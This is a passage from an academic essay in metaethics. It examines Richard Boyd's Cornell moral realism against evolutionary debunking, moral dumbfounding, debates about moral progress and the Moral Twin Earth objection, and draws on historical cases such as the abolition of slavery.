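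Williams thought that societies should put more effort into discovering their mistakes and be ready to change when they do. He did not conclude that people know nothing about right and wrong. A sceptic who wants to draw that conclusion from past moral beliefs has to call those beliefs mistakes. If she trusts our present judgement that exposing infants is wrong, then people have at least sometimes replaced a worse belief with a better one. If she says instead that people's opinions merely changed, she no longer has a record of errors to argue from.

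It also matters which beliefs people discarded. The medieval Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest, partly because lenders ruined the poor. As commerce grew, Christians came to accept ordinary interest but still thought it wrong to ruin the poor. This fits Boyd's picture, in which an early belief is right in one respect and later experience corrects the rest. The exposure of infants fits it less well. A Greek father who left a baby on a hillside knew that the baby needed milk and warmth, so knowing more about babies would not have stopped him.

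Many of the worst moral beliefs in history are of this second kind. People understood well enough what slaves, foreigners or unwanted children needed, but thought those needs mattered little or not at all. Better psychology corrects such beliefs only when they rest on false claims about what those people are like.

### Street on evolution and moral truth

Evolution may explain why people's concern was so uneven. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that we have reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. People who lived by these judgements tended to leave more descendants. If we had evolved differently, we would probably value other things. Darwin remarked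 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Street then presents realists with a dilemma. They can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then, she writes, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that certain judgements led people to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgements were true.

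Street denies that reflective equilibrium can solve the problem, because people can only assess some of their values in the light of others. In Ravish and Sirola's account, she argues that if natural selection distorted people's values as a whole, it also distorted the values they use to make corrections.

Boyd's theory changes this argument considerably, because it holds that goodness consists of things like food, safety, friendship and cooperation. If goodness were instead something remote from human life, such as conformity to a timeless law, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us towards it. But a woman who saw that her neighbour was ill could nurse him, and he might later do the same for her. Her judgement that illness was bad for him would have helped them both because it was correct. On this view, Street's simpler explanation and the realist's explanation are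 largely the same.

Sterelny and Fraser take up a similar idea. They note that evolutionary hypotheses have led many people to doubt that there are moral facts, but argue that some moral beliefs track facts about cooperation and the practices that support it. They claim only a partial vindication of moral thinking, because its history includes more than selection for accuracy. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses on which Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce rely. Those doubts don't help Boyd much, because he also needs evolution to have shaped people's judgements, in his case toward accuracy.

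Street asks realists like Boyd how they know that goodness is the natural property they say it is and not some other. Presumably they reached the view by reflecting on what they already thought good, such as health and friendship. But natural selection shaped those judgements. If ants could do philosophy, they might identify goodness with the welfare of the colony, and then explain in the same way why evolution had made them so good at recognising it.

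So Boyd's reply does assume the identification that Street questions. This does not defeat the reply, since scientific realists also rely on present science to explain why earlier scientists did well. Street makes an assumption too, because her claim that accuracy had nothing to do with the success of our ancestors' judgements is plausible only if moral truths are not largely truths about what helps people to live well together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* warns that explanations of morality in the name of science often rely on controversial philosophical assumptions like this one.

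Boyd gives a further reply to the charge of circularity in the addendum to his essay. Instead of relying on one moral theory to say which past judgements were errors, a realist can give a separate explanation for each theory that is still plausible and check how far the explanations agree. For instance, a Kantian and a consequentialist would both say that parents were right to comfort frightened children and wrong to expose unwanted ones. Street could answer that this agreement proves little, because the plausible theories all descend from the same evolved judgements and so are not independent sources.

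Even if Boyd is right about what goodness is, natural selection would have given people a lopsided view of it, making them quick to notice the needs of their children and allies and much less concerned about strangers. Ravish and Sirola defend Cornell realism by quoting Brink's point that cooperation and restraint usually benefit people, which gives them reason to develop concern for others. This explains concern for people one may need, but it does less to explain why anyone should care about strangers who can neither help nor harm them, even though strangers' needs count equally in Boyd's definition.

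### Kurth on error in science and ethics

Street concludes in favour of a kind of constructivism, on which values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. Those who doubt this may point out that people treat morality as something they can be wrong about, since they admit errors, argue, and change their minds for reasons, much as scientists do. Kurth (2013) compares science, morality and fashion to examine whether this resemblance favours realism. He relies on examples and on what we would ordinarily say, and reports no data about how people argue.

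Since talk about fashion allows for error too, Kurth asks whether morality resembles science in some stronger way. He considers three possibilities.

| What science has | Kurth's example or test | What he says about morality |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that explain events whatever anyone believes | A water spider walks on a lake but sinks at an oil slick | Unjust societies may tend towards unrest, but probably not if nobody in them feels that anything is wrong |
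| The possibility of deep error | Even our best-supported beliefs could be false | People can make mistakes without ever noticing, but deep error is doubtful |
| Inquiry that approaches independent facts | Scientists' beliefs come closer to how things are | Moral beliefs improve, but perhaps only by approaching what a fully informed judge would approve |

Kurth relies mainly on the idea of a fully informed judge. On this kind of constructivism, an act is wrong because an impartial person who knew all the relevant facts would disapprove of it. Ordinary people could then be wrong for centuries, but their opinions would improve as they learned more and listened to more kinds of people, because they would come closer to the judge's point of view. Kurth thinks this explains the abolition of slavery as well as realism does. Scientists' discarded theories suggest that their beliefs are constrained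 by something independent of them, but he thinks a record of discarded moral theories would not help the moral realist, because the constructivist can explain it in the same way.

Boyd could dispute the first row of the table. In 1882 and 1883, beriberi struck 169 of the 376 men on the Japanese training ship *Ryūjō* and killed 25. The crew lived largely on polished white rice, which lacks vitamin B1 but was a luxury that many recruits were glad to have. If badness consists partly in unmet human needs, the diet was bad for them, and its badness explains the deaths even though hardly anyone thought anything was wrong with it. But Kurth's constructivist can accept all this and add that the diet was bad because a fully informed judge would have disapproved of it.

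Kurth's argument therefore does little to weaken Boyd's claim that moral reasoning corrects itself, which Kurth's constructivist also accepts, but it does weaken Boyd's further claim that this self-correction supports realism. Boyd's best reply is to ask what the judge is like. A judge who knew everything but was indifferent to suffering might approve of the *Ryūjō*'s diet because it was cheap. If the constructivist insists that the judge must care about everyone's needs, she has to explain why that kind of judge is the right one, which is hard to do without already thinking that those needs matter.

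### Verdicts that people cannot defend

All this assumes that people who reason about morality will change their minds when they find good reason to. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, reported an experiment that seems to show otherwise. They interviewed 30 students about several stories. In the best known, a brother and sister called Mark and Julie sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a human body that was due for incineration.

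The interviewer argued with whatever reasons the students gave, reminding those who mentioned deformed babies, for instance, that Mark and Julie had used contraception. About four-fifths condemned the pair, and fewer than one in five changed their verdict. Many ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding". In 2001 he compared moral reasoning to the work of a lawyer defending a client rather than that of a scientist looking for the truth.

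Haidt and his colleagues never published the study in a journal, and later results vary widely. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people did not believe the siblings had done no harm, which gave them a good reason to object. After excluding those who thought the act might be harmful, or that it broke a rule that matters in itself, they counted only one dumbfounded person out of 53. Cillian McHugh and colleagues ran interviews like Haidt's in 2017, and in 17 per cent of the responses people admitted to having no reason. When the task was done on a computer, 20 per cent of students and 16 per cent of an online sample chose to admit it. In 2020 the same team replied to Royzman, having found that people who ticked a reason on a list had often not mentioned it beforehand, and that few applied it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common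 than Haidt's interviews suggested.

Boyd replies that it is often sensible to keep a belief one cannot defend. Ravish and Sirola quote his example of a layperson who believes that matter consists of atoms. She will probably get confused if pressed for reasons, but she should not give up the belief. She should defer, at least at first, to people who know more. Boyd thinks that ideal moral reasoning may likewise allow people to keep firm moral views even if they cannot answer a challenge at first. Ravish and Sirola add that Haidt needed a comparison group to show that people who reason about science are not dumbfounded in the same way.

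In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how they worked. After trying, the participants lowered their ratings. They had been dumbfounded about zips, but nobody would conclude that they should doubt that zips work.

But we can see that zips work, and the layperson's belief about atoms comes from chemists who can defend it with experiments. Someone who condemns Mark and Julie can likewise rely on psychologists' and geneticists' findings that incest usually does harm. However, people who condemned homosexuality in 1950 could defer to psychiatrists in the same way, and Boyd's advice would have preserved the psychiatrists' mistake.

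Ravish and Sirola partly recognise this. They say that a considered judgement must be open to contrary evidence, so a verdict that never yields to any should not count as one. They also cite Brink's objection that Haidt observed people at a single moment, and that they might have changed their minds later. A 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene supports Brink. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument for accepting what Mark and Julie did. When people answered at once, the quality of the argument made little difference, but when they had to think for two minutes first, the strong argument made them more tolerant than the weak one.

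### Reasoning in company

Ravish and Sirola think a Cornell realist should understand reflective equilibrium as a social process, and that most accounts are mistaken to describe it as one person putting her own beliefs in order. One person has limited experience and sympathy, and tends to overlook the faults in her own arguments. Other people can supply facts she lacks and challenge what she takes for granted.

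Ravish and Sirola mention that people already do something like reflective equilibrium in hospitals. When a patient cannot speak and doctors must decide whether to keep him on a ventilator, the family, nurses and doctors can each say what troubles them and question one another's assumptions. Alice Baderin, a critic of a similar proposal, objects that such a method is too ambitious and that it is unclear how it could handle so many opinions. Ravish and Sirola answer that reflective equilibrium is an ideal, which people apply a little at a time and never fully reach.

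Discussion helps people solve some problems. In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. About one in ten students working alone found the answer, compared with three-quarters of the groups. In such puzzles, though, a student who sees the answer can usually prove it to the others. Ravish and Sirola say that anyone who doubts that groups do equally well on moral questions begs the question against Cornell realists, who think that moral and scientific knowledge are alike. But whether they are alike is the point in dispute, so the puzzle cannot show that moral discussion works.

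A social process would deal quite well with Kelly and McGrath's imaginary killer. He might never change his mind, but his neighbours would not adopt his principle. It would deal much less well with errors most people share. Suppose 25 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 15 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do even worse. In discussion, unlike voting, one person can persuade the rest, but she has to see the mistake first.

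Ravish and Sirola admit that like-minded groups tend to stall or grow more extreme. They follow Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that everyone with a stake in a moral question should take part in answering it on equal terms. She points out that people can often identify bias and ignorance before they agree about what is right. By her standard, an assembly of slaveholders was poorly suited to debating slavery, even if its discussion was open, because it excluded enslaved people.

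This is the most useful part of the proposal, because it addresses the kind of error that Boyd's premise leaves in place. People who know what others need but do not think it matters may find that view harder to maintain when the others can respond. But not everyone can take part, and the newborn babies in Anand's trial, for example, could not have joined a discussion about anaesthetics.

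## What would show that ethics has made progress?

If moral reasoning corrects its own mistakes, it should have had some successes by now. Boyd's argument for scientific realism starts from the successes of science, and his argument about ethics needs a comparable record. People who try to supply that record often confuse moral change, moral improvement and the growth of moral knowledge.

Moral opinions can change without getting better. In 1900 most English people thought it shocking for a woman to smoke in the street, and by 1950 few did, but hardly anyone calls this a moral achievement. People's lives can also improve without anyone learning anything about morality. Abraham Lincoln freed the slaves of the rebel states in 1863 partly to win the war, and many of the soldiers who enforced his proclamation thought no better of black people than before. Moral knowledge grows only when people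 come to believe something true about how to treat one another, and believe it for good reasons. It can also grow without improving how people live. The critics of slavery whom Aristotle mentions may have known it was wrong, even though Athens kept its slaves.

Boyd's argument requires that moral knowledge has grown and that moral reasoning caused the growth. *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell 2018) has a slightly different subject. Buchanan and Powell count a better moral concept as progress in knowledge, but as moral progress only if it helps people behave better or have better motives or characters. They also exclude lucky improvements from moral progress. A list of welcome reforms therefore doesn't help Boyd much unless he also explains why they happened.

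### Explaining ourselves to Plato and Aristotle

Lenman doubts that ethics has a record like that of science. He imagines bringing Plato and Aristotle to the present by time machine and telling them about aeroplanes, light bulbs, computers and modern medicine. They know none of the physics, but they know that flying is hard, so they would conclude that our physicists must have got something right. Then we tell them that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread. Aristotle, who defended slavery, would probably not be impressed, and Plato, who deplored democracy, would be appalled.

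Anyone can recognise an aeroplane as a success without accepting the theories behind it, but it seems that people can recognise abolition as a success only if they already share the moral views that led to it. Lenman adds that if our ancestors had come to like slavery more and more, and had spread it everywhere, we would look back on that as progress too. Nearly any change in people's moral outlook will look like an improvement to those who end up with it, so we can conclude little from the fact that our own history looks like progress to us.

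This is a serious problem for Boyd, but the visitors might be easier to impress than Lenman allows. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and so are better off with a master. We could tell him that the United States freed four million people whose masters had said much the same about them, and that the share of black Americans who could read and write rose from about one in five in 1870 to about seven in ten by 1910. Plato thought that democracy tends to turn into tyranny. We could tell him that the Swiss have voted in national elections since 1848, though Swiss women only since 1971, and that Switzerland has not become a tyranny. This news might not convert either man, but they could see, without sharing our morality, that it counts against some of their beliefs.

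Some reforms have also produced results that their opponents wanted. In 1910 the Chicago reformer Jane Addams argued that women needed the vote partly because a mother in a city could not keep her children healthy unless the authorities dealt with the rubbish and bad milk. American states gave women the vote at different dates, which allowed the economist Grant Miller to compare them. He found in 2008 that when women gained the vote, public health spending rose sharply and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, which opponents of women's suffrage would also have welcomed.

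Evidence like this is the closest ethics comes to Lenman's aeroplane, but it is not very close. It shows that giving women the vote saved children's lives without showing that women have a right to vote, and Plato might say that a city has higher aims than keeping people alive.

Boyd relies more on experts than on outsiders. In "Finite Beings, Finite Goods" he says that the judgements of expert practitioners indicate what counts as an achievement in their field, although they can be wrong. Lenman answers that if we give special weight to today's experts, we will naturally conclude that abolition was progress. But an American in 1832 could have consulted Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, who published a long defence of slavery that year. We trust chemists partly because people who know no chemistry can see that their drugs and explosives work. It is much harder to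 find a similar check on which moralists to trust.

Lenman himself is fairly relaxed about judging the past by present standards, but he says this is largely because he is what Boyd would call a constructivist. If moral standards come from us, there is nothing embarrassing about using our own. Boyd thinks moral standards describe something largely independent of our opinions, so he has to explain why our standards should be closer to the truth than Aristotle's.

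### Looking for the removal of bias

We can sometimes assess how people came to change their minds before deciding whether they were right. For example, we know that a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if we don't know which side ought to win. Elizabeth Anderson applies this idea to Britain's abolition of slavery. In studies published in 2014 and 2016, she argues that we have reason to call a change in moral belief progress if it happened because people overcame a known source of bias.

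Power over others is one such source. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge the abilities and suffering of its victims, and they can go on doing so as long as nobody they must answer to contradicts them. Buchanan and Powell, who take up Anderson's point, give an example that Alexis de Tocqueville found in a French aristocrat's letter to her daughter. After some affectionate family news, she mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, all of them her neighbours, and she calls this a fine example. Inequality can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If the law keeps girls out of school, few women will be educated, and people will conclude that women cannot learn.

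The British campaign against the slave trade did much to correct this sort of bias, because the people who governed Britain began hearing from witnesses they had previously been able to ignore. Defenders of the trade said it trained seamen, and Parliament had few ways to check. Thomas Clarkson went to the ports, copied out the crew lists of slave ships, and found that about a fifth of the sailors died. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. In 1792 the House of Commons received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Most of the signatories could not vote.

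The same test can give unwelcome results, so it doesn't simply confirm the views we now hold. When Parliament voted to free the slaves in 1833, it gave their owners £20 million and required most of the freed people to go on working without pay as "apprentices". No slave had any say in these terms, so we have less reason to trust Parliament's judgement about the terms than its judgement that slavery should end.

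The test also distinguishes between changes that each seemed like progress at the time. In Louisiana, new voting rules cut the number of registered black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Southern whites were becoming surer that segregation was right while they were silencing the people best placed to object. Anderson's test counts against that change without relying on any judgment about segregation itself. This partly answers Lenman, since not every change in moral outlook passes the test.

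Anderson can answer the objection that her test presupposes a belief in equality. Plato would have said that inviting ignorant people into the argument adds errors to it, but she needs to assume only that the people left out know something that matters, not that everyone deserves a hearing. This is often easy to establish. Equiano, for example, knew what it was like below deck on a slave ship, and members of Parliament did not. The test is weaker when everyone has the facts and people disagree only about whose suffering counts.

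Buchanan and Powell argue that people may need some equality before they can judge well whether more equality would be progress. For example, women had to get into universities before anyone could see how well they did there. Boyd would say that if people start out nearly right, this apparently circular process can work in ethics, as it did when scientists used thermometers to correct thermometers. Buchanan and Powell are more cautious. They say moral judgements formed in better conditions are more reliable, but leave open whether being reliable means tracking facts independent of our reasoning.

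### Convergence on liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the overall pattern of moral change is evidence for realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies across the world have been moving towards liberalism, by which he means the broad view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. His figures come from 2014 or earlier.

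| | Earlier | By about 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Murders in Europe each year per 100,000 people | About 35 in 1300 | About 3 |
| Slavery | Many societies accepted it | Illegal in every country |
| Democracies | None by modern standards in 1800 | About half of all countries |
| Votes for women | Very rare before the 20th century | Nearly universal |

He also cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in small tribal societies are killings. Some of these figures measure behaviour rather than belief, and murder rates may have fallen because of better policing. But attitudes have changed too. In 1804 the American vice-president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable now.

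Huemer thinks the trend is too orderly to be chance. The changes cover many separate issues and fit a single outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. He argues that evolution works too slowly to explain this, since racism did not decline in the 1960s because racists started having fewer children. He doesn't think economics can explain it either. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but that would not explain why people turned against torture and came to support votes for women in the same period. He adds that natural selection and tradition would lead us to favour our own group, which liberals tell us not to do. Arguments like Street's would then cast more doubt on the old beliefs than on the new ones.

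In his own explanation, some people in every generation are slightly less biased than the rest and see slightly further. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted this, others could argue for tolerating atheists too. Reformers also tend to be more reflective than their opponents, and more of them are writers or teachers, so their views spread over centuries.

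One weakness of this argument is that the countries did not change independently. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1850 after British warships had started seizing slave ships in its harbours, and Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 partly because of American pressure. If liberal countries had the strongest navies, liberal values might have spread whether or not they were correct. Huemer can reply that modern astronomy also spread from a few places, often along with empires. But Egyptian astronomers can check modern astronomy for themselves, and it is less clear how they could check liberalism.

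Some of the trend has also stalled. Huemer wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe". For 2024 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years. A decade or two of reversal does not refute a claim about centuries, but it makes liberalism's success look less inevitable.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that opinions can converge for reasons other than good arguments, so a realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons. *Testing Moral Progress*, a blog post replying to Huemer, suggests that as people get richer they return to values like those of hunter-gatherers. Huemer had objected to a similar idea on the grounds that past aristocrats were rich but not at all liberal, though this tells us less about what happens when a whole society gets rich.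 Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) uses cultural evolution to explain how welcome moral changes came about, and denies that realists can account for progress. Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) also argues that anti-realists can explain the historical record better than Huemer can.

Huemer's explanation has a more basic difficulty. He thinks moral facts cause nothing, so he explains the abolition of slavery through people's beliefs. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, that slavery is unjust, and that people tend to abolish what they think unjust, so abolition was to be expected. A sceptic will deny that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, accepts that there has been progress but objects to explaining it by intuitions of facts that have no effects. Much of what shapes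 people's moral views, such as group loyalty or the prejudices around them, has no reliable connection with such facts. Leffler thinks an ordinary social explanation would be better, for instance that countries that trade come to think better of each other and fight less.

Leffler exempts Boyd and other Cornell realists, who hold that moral facts have effects. On their view, slavery was bad partly because of the harm it did to people, and that harm led them to run away, rebel and tell their stories, which changed other people's minds. This explanation is as ordinary as the one about trade. It requires no faculty of moral intuition, and historians can check each step. But it applies only where people responded to the harm, not where they gave in to British naval force.

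### Williams on agreement

The British philosopher Bernard Williams would not have been persuaded even by complete agreement. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he argued that science and ethics differ in how agreement would be explained, whether or not people ever reach it. If scientists all came to agree, the best explanation might be that their answer represents how things are. He allowed that people might come to agree about ethics too, but he thought it would be wrong to say that the way things are had guided them to it.

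Williams applied this to very general ethical claims, not to whether a particular act was cruel. If everyone on earth came to believe in equal rights, we might explain this by trade, schooling, war and the popularity of American films. If that explanation were complete, he would say, we would have no reason to add that equal rights had been there to discover.

Boyd can answer that an explanation of why moral opinions change would be incomplete if it left out what people are like. If people do badly without respect or a say in their own lives, societies that deny them these things will keep having trouble, and this may be part of why opinions change. Williams took this sort of view seriously, because he thought basing ethics on human nature was the only intelligible way to make it objective at that general level, but he did not expect this to succeed. Even if it did, he thought, people would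 mainly come to want a certain kind of life, and their agreement in belief would follow from that.

So Williams and Boyd disagree partly about human nature. If it leaves room for many different ways of living, agreement on one of them would be evidence about history rather than about the good. Boyd accepts this, since he admits that discovering two or more stable but incompatible balances of human goods would count against his realism.

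### Progress without moral truth

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argues that we should explain moral truth in terms of moral progress, rather than the reverse. According to Rottschaefer's *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism* (2012), Kitcher reached this view in *The Ethical Project* (2011) by studying how reformers changed their minds and finding no sign that they had perceived new moral facts. For example, John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker, felt uneasy about slavery, reflected on it in religious terms, and talked to other Quakers about it. Kitcher thinks realists cannot explain how someone gets from feeling troubled by another person's suffering to knowing that an institution is wrong.

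Philip Kitcher suggests that ethics serves a practical purpose. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably enough to keep the peace. Rules helped when their sympathy failed. Ethics made progress when the rules did this better, and later when they helped people live fuller lives. This progress need not involve discovering moral truths, just as farmers could improve the plough without there being a perfect plough to discover.

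Rottschaefer accepts most of this but thinks it commits Kitcher to realism. He draws on decades of research into how parents teach children right from wrong. Suppose Sonia hits her baby brother. Her mother can punish her, withdraw affection, or point out that she has hurt him. Psychologists have found that parents who mostly do the last of these are the best at getting children to adopt a rule as their own. Rottschaefer concludes that the baby's distress itself helps produce Sonia's belief that hitting him is wrong. If Woolman's unease was likewise a response to the slaves' suffering, something outside him guided him to his conclusion.

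The research supports this, but it proves less than Rottschaefer needs. A mother could also tell Sonia's older sister not to marry a man of another caste because it would break her grandmother's heart. The grandmother's distress would be real and might teach the girl the rule very effectively, but the rule would still be bad. Real harm can therefore lead people to false moral beliefs as well as true ones. Rottschaefer himself says that moral emotions supply only fallible data and that moral knowledge also needs some theory.

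Kitcher's account is close to Boyd's in practice, since the problems Kitcher thinks ethics should solve are mostly unmet human needs. He insists that these problems arise from objective features of people's situation, because otherwise any group could make progress just by changing what it wanted. Boyd would say that some rules solve these problems better than others because the people who made them had come to understand human needs more accurately. Kitcher could agree and still see no point in adding that these people had come to know about goodness.

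Buchanan and Powell think it is a mistake to define moral progress by a single function of morality, because an account that measures one kind of progress may miss others. People make moral progress when they follow sound rules better, when they act from better motives, and when they stop condemning things that were never wrong. Buchanan and Powell also refuse to measure progress by distance from an ideal society. An ideal close to our own society probably shares its faults, and we know too little about a remote one to be sure it would be good.

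They add that the way people achieve a reform matters. They contrast the end of slavery in the British Empire, which they call bloodless, with the American Civil War, which killed around 700,000 soldiers. This overstates the difference, since the authorities in Jamaica killed hundreds of slaves after a revolt in 1831–32 that helped to persuade Parliament to end slavery. But learning to reform societies with less bloodshed would be a further kind of progress.

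Buchanan and Powell present their list as provisional, the way scientists present a theory. Realists and their opponents can both accept it, so it is a useful guide to reform but not evidence for Boyd's theory in particular.

### Can the process alone show progress?

In *Progress and Regression*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi wants to keep the idea of progress without treating Western societies as the standard that others have yet to reach. In *Précis*, her summary of the book for a 2025 exchange in the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, Jaeggi (2025) proposes that we look at how a society changes and not at where it arrives. In her view, a society makes progress when it learns from its crises, and it regresses when something stops it from learning.

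She distinguishes a problem from a failure to deal with problems. When the rains fail in a farming society, people go hungry. If droughts are common and the society still builds no grain stores, something in its institutions is preventing it from learning, and it makes progress by fixing that. She does not think we need to know in advance what is good. Like Kitcher, she holds that progress comes first, and she quotes his remark that truth "is what you get by making progressive steps".

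If we could measure moral progress by how well people solve problems, Boyd could show that ethics had progressed without first assuming a moral theory. Sauer's *Trust the Process* (2025) argues that we cannot. The Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews were using experience to solve what they regarded as a problem, but they were not making moral progress. Sauer also thinks that a country makes progress when it extends marriage to gay couples, whether or not it has become any better at solving problems.

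Jaeggi could answer that the Nazis had stopped learning in a deeper sense, because their whole project rested on lies about Jews. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, thinks that answers of this kind already assume a view about who is right, because we say that people have learned something only if we think that what they now believe is true. Many supporters of Donald Trump regard strict limits on immigration as a lesson from experience. Fuerstein disagrees, and says that to explain why, he would have to argue that they are wrong about immigration, both factually and morally, and not just describe how they came to their opinion.

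Fuerstein prefers a standard from the American philosopher John Dewey, by which a society improves when its members become more satisfied with how they live, provided that they are well informed, have thought about it, and have some sympathy for one another. Fuerstein admits that this standard relies on liberal values such as equality and freedom, and that it will rank Sweden above Pakistan in the treatment of women. Sauer is less troubled by such comparisons. He argues that they don't justify invasion, just as adults may not invade primary schools because they read better than seven-year-olds.

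Anderson's test survives this criticism better than Jaeggi's because it relies on particular facts about who stood to gain from a belief and who had evidence against it. But it too needs an outside standard, since an unbiased group can still be mistaken. Boyd never tried to do without such a standard, and his cluster of human needs supplies one. But he has to show that it isn't just the standard of his own time and place.

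Following John Stuart Mill, Sauer suggests checking for progress by asking people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. But France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Still, most of the people in Guadeloupe who had lived both as slaves and as free people had no doubt which was better, and several hundred of them blew themselves up with gunpowder when French troops came to re-enslave them.

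The planters of Guadeloupe had also lived under both arrangements, and many of them wanted slavery back. The former slaves far outnumbered them, so a count of preferences would go against slavery. But a planter who thought that black people's preferences did not matter would have rejected the count, so its result would not have shown him that he was wrong.

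## Why moral disagreement persists

When Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe, the planters thought it good and the people he re-enslaved thought it a crime. If "good" had meant "good for planters" when a planter used it, both sides could have been right. Boyd's argument requires that they were talking about the same thing, because later moral views can improve on earlier ones only if they share a subject. He therefore has to explain how moral disagreement is possible before he explains why it persists.

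### How people with different beliefs can share a subject

Many doctors in 1800 thought that consumption was an inherited weakness of the lungs. In 1882 Robert Koch found that a bacterium causes it. If a word referred to whatever fit the description its users had in mind, Koch would not have corrected those doctors, because he would have been talking about something else.

Boyd holds that a word refers to something when causal connections between that thing and people's use of the word tend, over time, to make what they say with it more nearly true. He calls this epistemic access. Doctors in 1800 could recognise easy cases of consumption by the fever, the wasting and the bloody cough. They taught their students some true things about it, such as that it killed many young adults, and families deferred to them about who had it. Through these connections the disease influenced what people said,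 so their opinions about it could improve. Doctors sometimes mistook lung cancer for consumption, but the word still referred to the disease, because Boyd requires only a tendency towards the truth.

Boyd thinks that human needs have influenced the use of "good" in the same way. He points out that translators already rely on this when they identify another language's moral words by looking for the ones people use to discuss what helps and harms human beings. People can therefore hold very different beliefs about goodness and still be talking about the same thing.

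Boyd adds that the use of a word must give people significant access to the thing it refers to, and not to other things. Critics have focused on this requirement because different things might influence the use of "good" in different places.

### Moral Twin Earth

The critics' best-known argument adapts a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. He concluded that "water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to XYZ when Twin Earthlings use it, and that this was already true in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew modern chemistry.

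Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons built a moral version in 1991. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, gives a clear account of the argument, which goes like this:

1. Suppose that one natural property causally regulates how people on Earth use "good" and "right", as Boyd says. For simplicity, suppose a consequentialist theory describes it, so that it is something like producing the most happiness.
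2. People on Moral Twin Earth use the same words for the same purposes. They judge actions and characters with them, and they usually try to do what they call "right".
3. A different property regulates their use. It is something like obeying rules that everyone could accept, whatever the results. The difference comes from temperament, since Twin Earthlings feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less strongly.
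4. On Boyd's theory, "right" then refers to one property here and another there, just as "water" does.
5. So if an Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it is not, they do not contradict each other.
6. But they seem to disagree. An Earthling who learns about XYZ will stop insisting that the Twin Earthlings' "water" is H₂O. An Earthling who learns why the Twin Earthlings object to the killing will still think they are wrong.
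7. So Boyd's theory is false of moral words.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons call Boyd's theory chauvinistic because it ties the meaning of "good" too closely to one group's use of the word. They replace the Twin Earthlings with Martians who would arrive at a different moral theory from ours even if both species reasoned as well as possible. If humans and Martians met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the translations would be wrong and the arguments pointless. Horgan and Timmons think his account of language turns the moral realism he set out to defend into relativism.

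### Two replies

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen answers that Horgan and Timmons leave out part of Boyd's theory. On that theory, "good" refers to goodness only if people's use of the word tends to bring their beliefs closer to the truth about goodness. So we have to ask what would happen as people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth went on reasoning, without bias or flukes.

If the inhabitants of the two planets come to agree, then probably one property regulated both groups' use of moral terms all along, and they began with rival theories of it. In that case, Boyd's theory implies that they were disagreeing, though Horgan and Timmons say it cannot.

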